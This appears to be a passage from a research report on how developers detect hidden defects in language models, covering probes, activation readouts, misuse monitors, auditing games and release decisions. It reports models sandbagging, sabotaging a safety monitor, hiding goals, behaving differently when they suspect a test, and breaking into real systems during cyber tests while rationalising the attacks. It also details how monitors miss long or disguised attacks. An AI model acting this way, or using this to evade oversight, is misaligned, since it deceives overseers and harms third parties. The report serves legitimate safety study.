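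Two further comparisons are easy to run. Researchers can compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the transcript. If the classifier does as well, the probe may save money but adds little new evidence. They can also retrain the probe on shuffled labels. If it still beats chance on new examples, information has leaked from the test into the training data.

Even if a probe passes all these checks, researchers need an intervention to show that the model uses the property. Training pressure can also weaken the signal a probe detects, so the developer has to repeat the checks on the final weights.

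### The Jacobian lens

A probe requires labelled examples for each property, but a readout can reveal concepts that nobody specified in advance. One way to build a readout is to reuse the language model's last step, which multiplies the final activation by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, to score each possible next token. An activation from a middle layer isn't yet in the right form for this matrix. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, approximately converts it.

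A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. In this case, it records how much each number in the final activation would change if a number in the earlier activation changed slightly. Researchers calculate it at many token positions in sample text, take the average, and apply the unembedding:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\bar{J}_\ell\,h_\ell, \qquad \bar{J}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial h_L^{(n)}}{\partial h_\ell^{(n)}}$$

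Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $h_L$ is the final layer's activation, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The highest-scoring tokens are those that this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output. If a model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas in two steps, a good readout from a middle layer should include "Texas", even though the model never outputs it.

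Averaging can hide an effect that depends on context. Suppose a direction raises the score for "test" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the lens does not detect the effect, even though the direction changes the score in every context.

Some token positions also contribute very noisy sensitivities, and the original lens gives every position equal weight. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refinement called the J++ lens. It groups similar activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. It also filters out tokens that appear spuriously, and calculates the sensitivities with a method borrowed from another refinement, the R-lens. In their tests, the J++ lens revealed intermediate steps in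 a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens or the R-lens, though they present this work as preliminary.

The refined lens still uses one fixed matrix per layer and can describe an activation only with tokens from the vocabulary. Even if "test" doesn't appear in a readout, the model may represent being tested in a form the lens can't express.

### Activation verbalisers

An activation verbaliser is a language model, sometimes a copy of the one under study, that researchers train to take an activation as input and answer questions about it in full sentences. An assessor could ask it whether the studied model represents its situation as a test. The answer might come from the studied model's computation, but it might also come from the verbaliser's general knowledge or from the prompt, since activations carry a lot of information about the prompt.

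*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compares verbalisers with a language model that sees only the original text. On a set of tasks previously used to evaluate verbalisers, the text-only model did as well or better, so success on those tasks doesn't require access to activations. The researchers also tried to reconstruct the prompt from the activations. If this is possible, a verbaliser could do this implicitly and answer from the reconstructed text.

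This is a particular problem for evaluation awareness. A test scenario with a fictional company and an obvious temptation contains clues any careful reader could notice, so a verbaliser's output of "this is a test" may reflect its own judgement of the prompt. Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview silently represented being tested in about 29% of sessions would therefore be stronger evidence if a text-only reader of the same sessions gave a clearly different result. Cooney and colleagues also warn that reliable, general evidence about a model's beliefs can be hard to get from its activations.

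### Long prompts and unfamiliar attacks

The monitors that developers have described for live use mostly look for harmful requests from users, not deception by the model. Such requests are easier to label, because an expert can read one and judge whether it asks for help with an attack. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. The language model computes the activations anyway, so running a probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues put it at less than a ten-thousandth of what a language-model monitor uses.

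Their simplest probe averages its score over all $n$ tokens in the prompt:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j$$

Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 10 and every other token scores −1. A prompt with 100 harmful tokens and 100 others averages 4.5, above a threshold of zero. If the same request is inside a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is about −0.99, and the probe misses it.

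The obvious alternative is to use the highest-scoring part of the prompt. One version calculates a running average that favours recent tokens and takes its peak, but this gives harmless text many more chances to trigger a flag. The probe the researchers chose for further experiments uses learned weights to average the scores within each window of ten tokens, then takes the highest average.

| Monitor | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
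|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 8.20% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, peak of running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 75.41% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 14.15% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 11.48% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.67% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

The selected probe solved most of the problem with long prompts, though it wasn't trained on any. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. Neither approach is enough for unfamiliar attacks. In a test where Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised harmful requests by rewriting them as part of a story, the selected probe missed more than two-fifths of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about a fifth. A developer who reported only the result for short attacks would make the monitor look much more dependable than it is.

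### Why most flags are false

Harmful cases are rare in ordinary use, so even a small false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than real detections. If a share $\pi$ of cases is bad, and the monitor catches a share $d$ of these and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose one case in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor detects 95% of bad cases and has a 1% false-positive rate. Among a million cases, 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. So 95 of its 10,094 flags, or 0.94%, are correct. For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%.

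A developer can't reasonably refuse 10,000 harmless requests to stop 95 bad ones, and having people investigate every flag would be slow and expensive. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real cases. A second monitor can examine the flagged cases more carefully. If it keeps 95% of the real cases and clears 99% of the false alarms, about 90 real flags and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are real.

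This calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If the second tends to flag the same harmless cases as the first, more false alarms will remain. The second also can't catch a bad case that the first didn't flag, so the first should have a low threshold and send on many doubtful cases.

### Two-stage monitors

Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies cases with very low or very high scores and sends the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to the language model. The combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. Their error measure counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, partly because harmful requests are rare. A developer who judged the relative harm of these two errors differently would choose different thresholds.

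Anthropic uses its probe as a first stage and never lets it refuse an exchange on its own. The system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes. If its score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, evaluates the exchange. The final score combines both:

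$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For a month from December 2025, the researchers ran the system on real traffic as a shadow deployment, a trial in which its decisions were recorded but not enforced. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second-stage classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. The full system needed about 40 times less computation than an earlier one in which a language-model classifier read every exchange.

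The traffic figures don't show how many of those refusals were correct. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, only 100 of the 500 refusals would be correct, even if every harmful exchange were caught. That error rate may be acceptable when a false alarm deprives a user of one answer, but a single refusal would be poor grounds for banning someone.

The two stages seem to make different mistakes. On past jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone. People paid to break the full system spent about 1,700 hours on some 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, but no method that obtained detailed answers to all eight target questions.

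The comparison on past jailbreaks used exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens, while the harmless long prompts in the Gemini experiments averaged more than 900,000. A developer whose model accepts prompts that long would need to test the probe at that length, because an attack the first stage misses never reaches the second.

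## Tests of internal methods on models with known hidden defects

Researchers can score a monitor on requests that experts have labelled, but they cannot check an audit of a production model this way, because nobody can label the model as having or lacking a hidden objective.

To test auditing methods, researchers train a known flaw into a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. They can then measure how often auditors miss the flaw and, if some of the models are clean, how often auditors report a flaw that isn't there. Several of the best-known studies left out clean models, so their false-alarm rates are unknown.

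### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model with a secret goal of exploiting flaws in reward models. The teams did not know the goal.

The training relied partly on invented documents. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) adopted the technique for a larger study, and its instructions include a sample background story that matches the model in the game. In the story, a fictional Oxford study examines more than 500 reward models and finds that they favour habits users dislike. A fictional follow-up finds that reward models also give extremely low scores to answers that blame a model's behaviour on flaws in its training. A model that absorbs such documents and learns to seek high scores has an incentive to adopt these habits and hide the reason for them. Marks and colleagues also trained their model to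 resist attempts to make it confess.

Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu count this as a success for interpretability, because the teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without data access. But if that team lacked the data, the comparison can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the data. The data may also have been unusually helpful. A team that could search documents like the sample story might find the reward-model flaws described in plain English. A developer's ordinary training data is unlikely to describe an objective that the developer never intended.

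Four teams are also a small sample. If each had only a 25% chance of success, three or more would still succeed about 5% of the time. Anthropic has since released an open-source replication of the model, so outside researchers can try their own methods on it.

### Automated auditors

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* described a language-model agent that can play repeatedly because it starts afresh each time. The agent can chat with the model being tested, search the training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one example, internal readings suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by chatting with it.

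A single agent found the hidden goal of the model from the 2025 game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. At least one of four independent agents would find the goal $1 - 0.87^4$, or about 43%, of the time. If the researchers ran more than four, either they lost some correct findings when combining the results or the agents tended to fail together.

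Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. The researchers developed the agent on this same model, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model may be lower.

A newer tool for reading activations may reduce auditors' need for a model's training data. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, gave agents a natural language autoencoder, which describes each activation in words that must contain enough information to rebuild it. On an intentionally misaligned model, these agents beat the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This is better evidence for internal methods than the original game, in which some teams had the training data and one did not.

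Anthropic also built a red-teaming agent that only converses with the model being tested. It found seven of ten planted behaviours without reading any activations, but a person then had to review many possibly concerning transcripts.

### Internal and behavioural tools in AuditBench

AuditBench compares the two kinds of tool on the same models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional model called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They taught each behaviour to some models through example conversations and to others through invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of discreet answers or with a stricter version that also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours,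 two teaching methods and two versions of the training against confessing gave 56 models.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right, even if the other nine were wrong. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the tests could not measure a false-alarm rate.

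With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were behavioural:

- continuing a piece of raw text outside the chat format (58.0%)
- writing the user's next message instead of a reply (53.2%)
- completing a reply whose opening words the tool had chosen (51.6%)

In each case, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, and the tool returned all of the target's outputs. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these techniques did no better than chat.

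The five internal tools were a sparse autoencoder, an activation verbaliser, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer's activations. They helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter concealment training, they lowered average success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

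Across all 56 models, the gains and losses nearly cancel out, and the internal tools average about 35%. Steering towards honesty lowered the success rate the most, to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent wasted time investigating them. The other four tools together average 38% to 39%, still almost 20 points below the best behavioural tool.

Internal tools did help the agent find some behaviours. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE, which revealed features related to regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with the verbaliser and in 15 with each of two behavioural tools. No internal tool helped with the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers. The tools read activations on 50 general prompts, which may never have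 triggered that behaviour. When the agent instead had the model write user messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

Some failures came from the agent. One model hardcoded the expected answers to programming tests, and the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent still asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may use such evidence better.

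The behavioural tools' lead may not carry over to other models either. Raw-text continuation succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because it resembles their training data. On models trained on conversations and given the stricter concealment training, no tool of either kind outperformed chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Deliberate underperformance

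*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) is a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones, and gave some of the benign models habits meant to look suspicious. A blue team had to tell the two kinds apart. It could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model that it knew to be benign.

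| Model | Type | What the red team did |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | Trained it to imitate the weaker Llama model on many tasks unless the prompt contained a password |
| Oak | Sandbagging | Trained it to underperform on hacking exercises unless the tool descriptions had a particular indentation |
| Baobab | Benign | Trained it to overuse double negatives and repeat multiple-choice options |
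| Maple | Benign | Trained it to switch languages occasionally while reasoning |
| Yew | Benign | Added layers with no effect to a copy of the weaker Llama model |

The passwords let the researchers confirm that the sandbaggers still had the abilities they were hiding.

In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It caught Oak but also flagged all three benign models, and recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. The team put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, although Yew was functionally the same as the reference model the team trusted. The team had expected a stronger model, so Yew's ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. The team's stated probabilities may be exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% confidence to win.

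The probes had given better evidence than the blue team realised. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tasks, and later analysis showed that they fell significantly when the researchers supplied the password. But Baobab's double negatives also set off its probe, and the probes on Oak did not detect its sandbagging. Maple looked suspicious only because the blue team had set its baseline from a small sample of harmless chats. The blue team couldn't establish what the probes were detecting, so it gave them little weight.

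In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct solution from a stronger model, expecting a model that was holding back to improve more than one that lacked the ability. Cedar improved sharply, and the blue team raised its estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. It also cleared Maple, but it still suspected Baobab and Yew and no longer flagged Oak. It had run out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

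This kind of training requires access to the weights, but the evidence is behavioural because it is a change in test scores. It also raises false alarms, as when Baobab improved by 10 points on difficult science questions without having sandbagged on them. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the test task mainly to remove possible sandbagging, so that the developer can measure the model's abilities more accurately. Training on other tasks was much less reliable, because a model can hold back on some tasks and not others.

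The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers. The SAEs revealed some potentially suspicious features, but it was unclear whether a blue team that didn't know the answers could have used them without also flagging benign models.

An earlier trial game used simpler models, and its benign models had no distracting habits. The blue team used transcripts and prompts to catch one of two sandbagging models, and raised no false alarms. The false-alarm rate therefore seems to depend heavily on how oddly the benign models behave. Production models have many harmless oddities, so a method tested only on well-behaved benign models may raise more false alarms on them.

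### Saboteurs that did not hide

A behavioural audit can work well when the model does little to hide its flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releases. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, which a human auditor used to classify the models.

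The auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. In one transcript, a model that had to repair a crashing safety monitor instead made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists. Another wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts for the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured those transcripts' scores, and the summary reports omitted them. The saboteurs were also harder to distinguish because the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. All three saboteurs would have stood out on their average scores if compared with the released Sonnet 4.5.

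Two clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in two attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is 78%. No version of the audit used internal tools, so it doesn't show whether they would have helped. The audit does imply that, on saboteurs like these, an internal method would be worth adding only if it saved time or could work without the human auditor.

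### From planted to natural defects

A planted defect may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. An agent could infer the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately by comparing activations before and after it than by prompting the model. A defect that developed gradually over a whole training run might not leave such a small, readable change.

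Fine-tuning can also leave accidental clues. In an early version of AuditBench, some models learned from faulty data to write an invented user message after their own reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Without that correction, an auditor might have learned to recognise the training error instead of the hidden behaviour.

Other differences make planted defects harder to find. The red team in the sandbagging game trained its models to underperform directly, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbagged for its own purposes might reveal this in its chain of thought. The red team also chose behaviours that it expected to confuse the auditors, which developers would not do in ordinary training. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that training may restore the abilities of password-locked models more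 easily than those of a model with its own reasons to sandbag.

Auditors in these games also know there may be a defect to find. This can make them more persistent, but it can also make them suspicious of ordinary mistakes, as Yew showed. In a routine release assessment, auditors may instead be biased towards finding nothing, especially if the developer hopes for a clean result.

Anthropic tested whether three tools that had helped in earlier auditing games on fine-tuned models would also help a language model predict a target model's behaviour. The predictor could use a tool up to five times to read the target's activations. It did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone, across two target models and three families of predictor. The tools sometimes provided useful information, for example that the target was probably generating a random integer between two limits,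 but this didn't improve the overall results. Predicting behaviour is a different task from uncovering a secret goal, so the tools may still be useful for audits. But a developer can't assume that a tool will be as useful on a production model as it was on a model with a planted flaw.

The table gives the results as each study measured them. Blank cells have no comparable figure.

| Study | Defect | Access | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Best behavioural baseline |
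|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 auditing game | Secret goal of exploiting reward models | Differed between teams; one had no data access | 3 of 4 teams | | |
| Anthropic, investigator agent | Same secret goal | Chat, training data and internal tools | 13% alone; 42% combined | | |
| Anthropic, red-teaming agent | Ten planted behaviours | Chat | 7 of 10 | | This audit was behavioural |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 behaviours in 56 models | Chat plus one internal tool | About 35% on average | | 58.0% |
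| Taylor and colleagues, trial game | Two simple sandbaggers | Transcripts and prompts | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | This audit was behavioural |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Two sandbaggers built to evade detection | Transcripts, prompts and probes | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Same two sandbaggers | Same, plus training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Three overt saboteurs | Chat and written reasoning | 3 of 3 with a human; 1 of 3 without | 0 of 2 with a human | This audit was behavioural |

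## How developers have used internal evidence when releasing models

Developers who examine a production model's activations before release have no known correct answers to check their findings against, so they can only weigh the findings alongside other evidence. Most published examples of this practice come from Anthropic, which has included internal evidence in its system cards since September 2025. The evidence has changed how the company describes its models and interprets its tests, but it doesn't appear to have stopped or delayed a release.

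### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests reportedly fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, which cast doubt on the result. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the company's first to use mechanistic interpretability, partly to find out how much the good results depended on that recognition.

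*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's researchers found that evaluation awareness grew during post-training, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. SAE features related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", also became active more often. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, such features were active when the model read a series of emails designed to trick it into blackmail.

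The researchers then ran a steering experiment, which had roughly four steps.

1. They chose directions that seemed to represent being in a test. Some were SAE features. Others came from pairs of prompts that presented a scenario as fictional or as real, with the difference between the activations giving the direction.
2. They steered the model against these directions while it worked through the tests.
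3. They checked whether the model still wrote that it might be in a test.
4. They compared the rate of misaligned responses with the rate in unsteered runs.

Steering made Sonnet 4.5 much less likely to mention being tested, and in some cases the model misbehaved more often. The rate of misalignment reportedly rose from 0% to about 8%.

The model may have been behaving well because it recognised the tests, which is the obvious explanation, but steering can also cause misbehaviour by damaging the model. Suppose an activation has a reading of 3 along a direction $v$ of length 1 when the model suspects a test, and 0 when it doesn't. Subtracting $3v$ removes the signal, but subtracting $5v$ leaves a reading of −2, which may never occur in ordinary use, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably. The model might then make a harmful choice because it had lost track of its instructions.

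Researchers can test whether steering causes general damage to the model by also steering with control directions, such as unrelated SAE features scaled to the same length. Suppose the model gave no misaligned responses in 100 runs without steering and eight in 100 runs with it. If ten control directions each produced at most one misaligned response in 100 runs, general damage would be an unlikely cause of the eight. If they each produced between five and nine, the increase would be almost no evidence about evaluation awareness.

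Even good controls don't rule out a third explanation, which is that suppressing a feature for "AI safety" might weaken the model's safety reasoning as well as its recognition of tests. The steered model would then behave worse in real use too, and the 8% would overstate how often the unmodified model misbehaves when it treats a situation as real. To check this, researchers could apply the same steering to replayed conversations that show no signs of being tests. They could also apply it to models with planted defects, such as those Hua has worked on that were trained to act differently in evaluations, because researchers know what steering should uncover in them.

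Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests influenced some of its behaviour, even when it did not mention being tested, but still released the model. Transformer points out that the steered model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models, so even its higher rate of misaligned behaviour was no reason to prefer the models already in use.

### Spoken and unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

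For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used steering in a wider set of tests, including automated behavioural audits, tests of harmful behaviour during autonomous work, tests of deception and flattery, and a benchmark of biology knowledge.

In a system card passage quoted by thezvi, Anthropic reports that suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour in the audits. The model became more willing to follow harmful system prompts and to help with misuse. Steering had limited effects on the other tests. This is some evidence that it did not damage the model generally, since a badly damaged model should also do worse on biology questions. Subtler damage could still impair the model's judgement about requests without affecting its recall of facts.

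Anthropic considered two interpretations of the increase. Opus 4.6 might help with misuse more often in real use than in tests, in which case the unsteered audit was too optimistic. Or checking for signs of a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse. Real attempts would then raise the same suspicion and lead to the same refusals, and the unsteered audit would be about right. thezvi suggests that it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is correct. One way would be to check whether real misuse attempts from earlier deployments activate the same representations.

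The steering also seems to have been incomplete. It reduced how often Opus 4.6 wrote about being tested but, by at least some measures, had little effect on unspoken awareness. The steered audit therefore doesn't show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If unspoken awareness also restrains the model, the true effect of awareness could be larger than the one Anthropic measured.

Anthropic separately estimated the model's unspoken awareness of being tested, using the natural language autoencoders that it later gave to auditing agents. In a blackmail test much like the one that Claude Opus 4 had failed, an engineer planned to shut Opus 4.6 down. The model declined to blackmail him, gave an ethical reason and did not mention a test, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. But the readout of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario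 designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, the readouts indicated awareness of a test more than 5% of the time, though in most of them the model's written reasoning rarely mentioned one.

The gap between written and internal signs is worrying, but the internal readouts may partly reflect how contrived the prompts look. The steering result is better evidence of influence because steering changed the model's behaviour, but it applies only to the tests where that happened.

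Opus 4.6's card also has a section on model diffing, which compares the model's internals with those of another model. Suppressing evaluation awareness had a larger effect on deception in Opus 4.7 than in Opus 4.6. By then, Anthropic presented its internal analyses as an established part of the assessment. It released both models knowing only partly how they would behave if they had no suspicion of being tested.

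### Signs of concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic examined what Claude Mythos Preview represented internally while it was breaking rules. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a page in a set of unofficial notes on the system card, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot of the model from post-training, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The autoencoder's features had labels such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic estimated which features mattered for the model's actions using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each feature.

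According to *Section 4a* of the notes, when the model did something it was not allowed to do, representations of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation were regularly active, even when its written reasoning contained no sign of them. A monitor that read only the reasoning could therefore have missed what the model was doing.

Some feature labels indicate more about intent than others. A "rootkit/backdoor" feature would presumably be active whenever the model handled malicious code, even in authorised security work. "Avoiding suspicion" is closer to an intention, but that feature might also be active on a passage about someone else avoiding suspicion. The most useful test would compare the forbidden task with a permitted one that required the same commands. If the concealment features were active only during the forbidden task, they would be much harder to explain as a response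 to the subject matter.

Anthropic also used SAE features to search for problems during training. *Section 4b* describes an automated system that sampled transcripts from post-training, flagged those where a feature for a concept such as deception or reward hacking was in its top 1% of activity, grouped the results and filtered them for worrying behaviour. Because the threshold is relative, the system flags 1,000 of every 100,000 transcripts for each feature whether or not the model has done anything wrong. The flags can help researchers find transcripts worth reading, but their number doesn't measure how often the model deceives. To compare snapshots of the model, researchers would need a fixed threshold and would have to check that the feature still represented the same concept later in training.

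Anthropic derived emotion vectors by comparing activations on stories about characters who felt different emotions. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that the model took more destructive actions when steered towards positive emotions and fewer when steered towards negative ones. This is the opposite of what one might expect from the vectors' labels alone. Perhaps the negative emotions include something like worry, which makes the model more careful.

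Anthropic decided separately whether to release the model to its own staff, who would use it before any customer did. For the first time, it set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before making the model available in internal tools that let it act autonomously. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about 12 assessments in parallel and found no coherent misaligned goals. But according to *Section 4a*, the tests missed the most worrying behaviours, which emerged only later. The review, which included internal evidence, had cleared the model for staff use too confidently.

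Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to trusted organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The evidence of concealment does not explain this decision either. In its April risk update, Anthropic judged the overall risk from the model's alignment to be very low but higher than for previous models, and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on reducing risk.

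Claude Mythos 5, the next Mythos model, had a similar problem. Anthropic reports in its system card that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive". In behavioural tests, the model did about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. This kind of misbehaviour soon caused real incidents, and Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release had not shown how severe the problem was.

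### Investigating attacks on real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a secret piece of data on a fictional target's computers. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products.

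Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth after discovering that this search had missed some transcripts. It then scanned a wider set of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as severe. The fourth incident dated from January and involved an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6, so Anthropic's records already contained a relevant failure when it released that model.

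Anthropic's first account described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as part of a simulation. In the September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on their statements alone. By then it had also used evidence from follow-up questions, resampling and interpretability.

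Resampling means running the model again from a chosen point in the transcript. Researchers can edit what the model sees and check whether it acts differently. This is behavioural evidence, but it tests a stated reason much as an intervention on activations does. If a model attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, clear signs that the target is real should stop it.

| Model | What it did | Result of resampling | Finding from interpretability |
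|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and used stolen credentials to enter a security vendor's database | Clearer signs of a real network made little difference; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous | Weak evidence that some statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than it |
| Internal research model | Broke into third-party accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real | It continued the attack in most other runs | Weak evidence that it rationalised what it saw so that it could continue |
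| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | It attacked much less often when given clues that it had no authorisation | |

The resampling result is the main evidence about Mythos 5. The attack continued when the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation became harder to hold, so that belief can't fully explain the attack. Anthropic also showed individual outputs from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real, which suggests that the model in the incident interpreted the same evidence in a biased way.

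Internal evidence supports the same conclusion, but Anthropic describes it as weak. Such evidence is hard to interpret because a model can represent an idea without believing it. When Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and decided that it was not, its activations presumably contained the idea of a real internet whatever it believed. To show that the model privately believed the network was real, researchers would need to distinguish that belief from the mere idea and then show that the belief affected the model's next action.

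Anthropic used the incident transcripts to test new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5, however, would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and the company's new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. The reasoning monitors' failure strengthens the case for monitors that read activations, though only a test on the same transcripts would show whether those would have caught the attack.

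Anthropic has since added a simulated test in which the only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. This suggests an improvement, but the test doesn't show what they would do on a real network.

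In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), testers had deliberately allowed internet access, which was their normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, but the attack failed.

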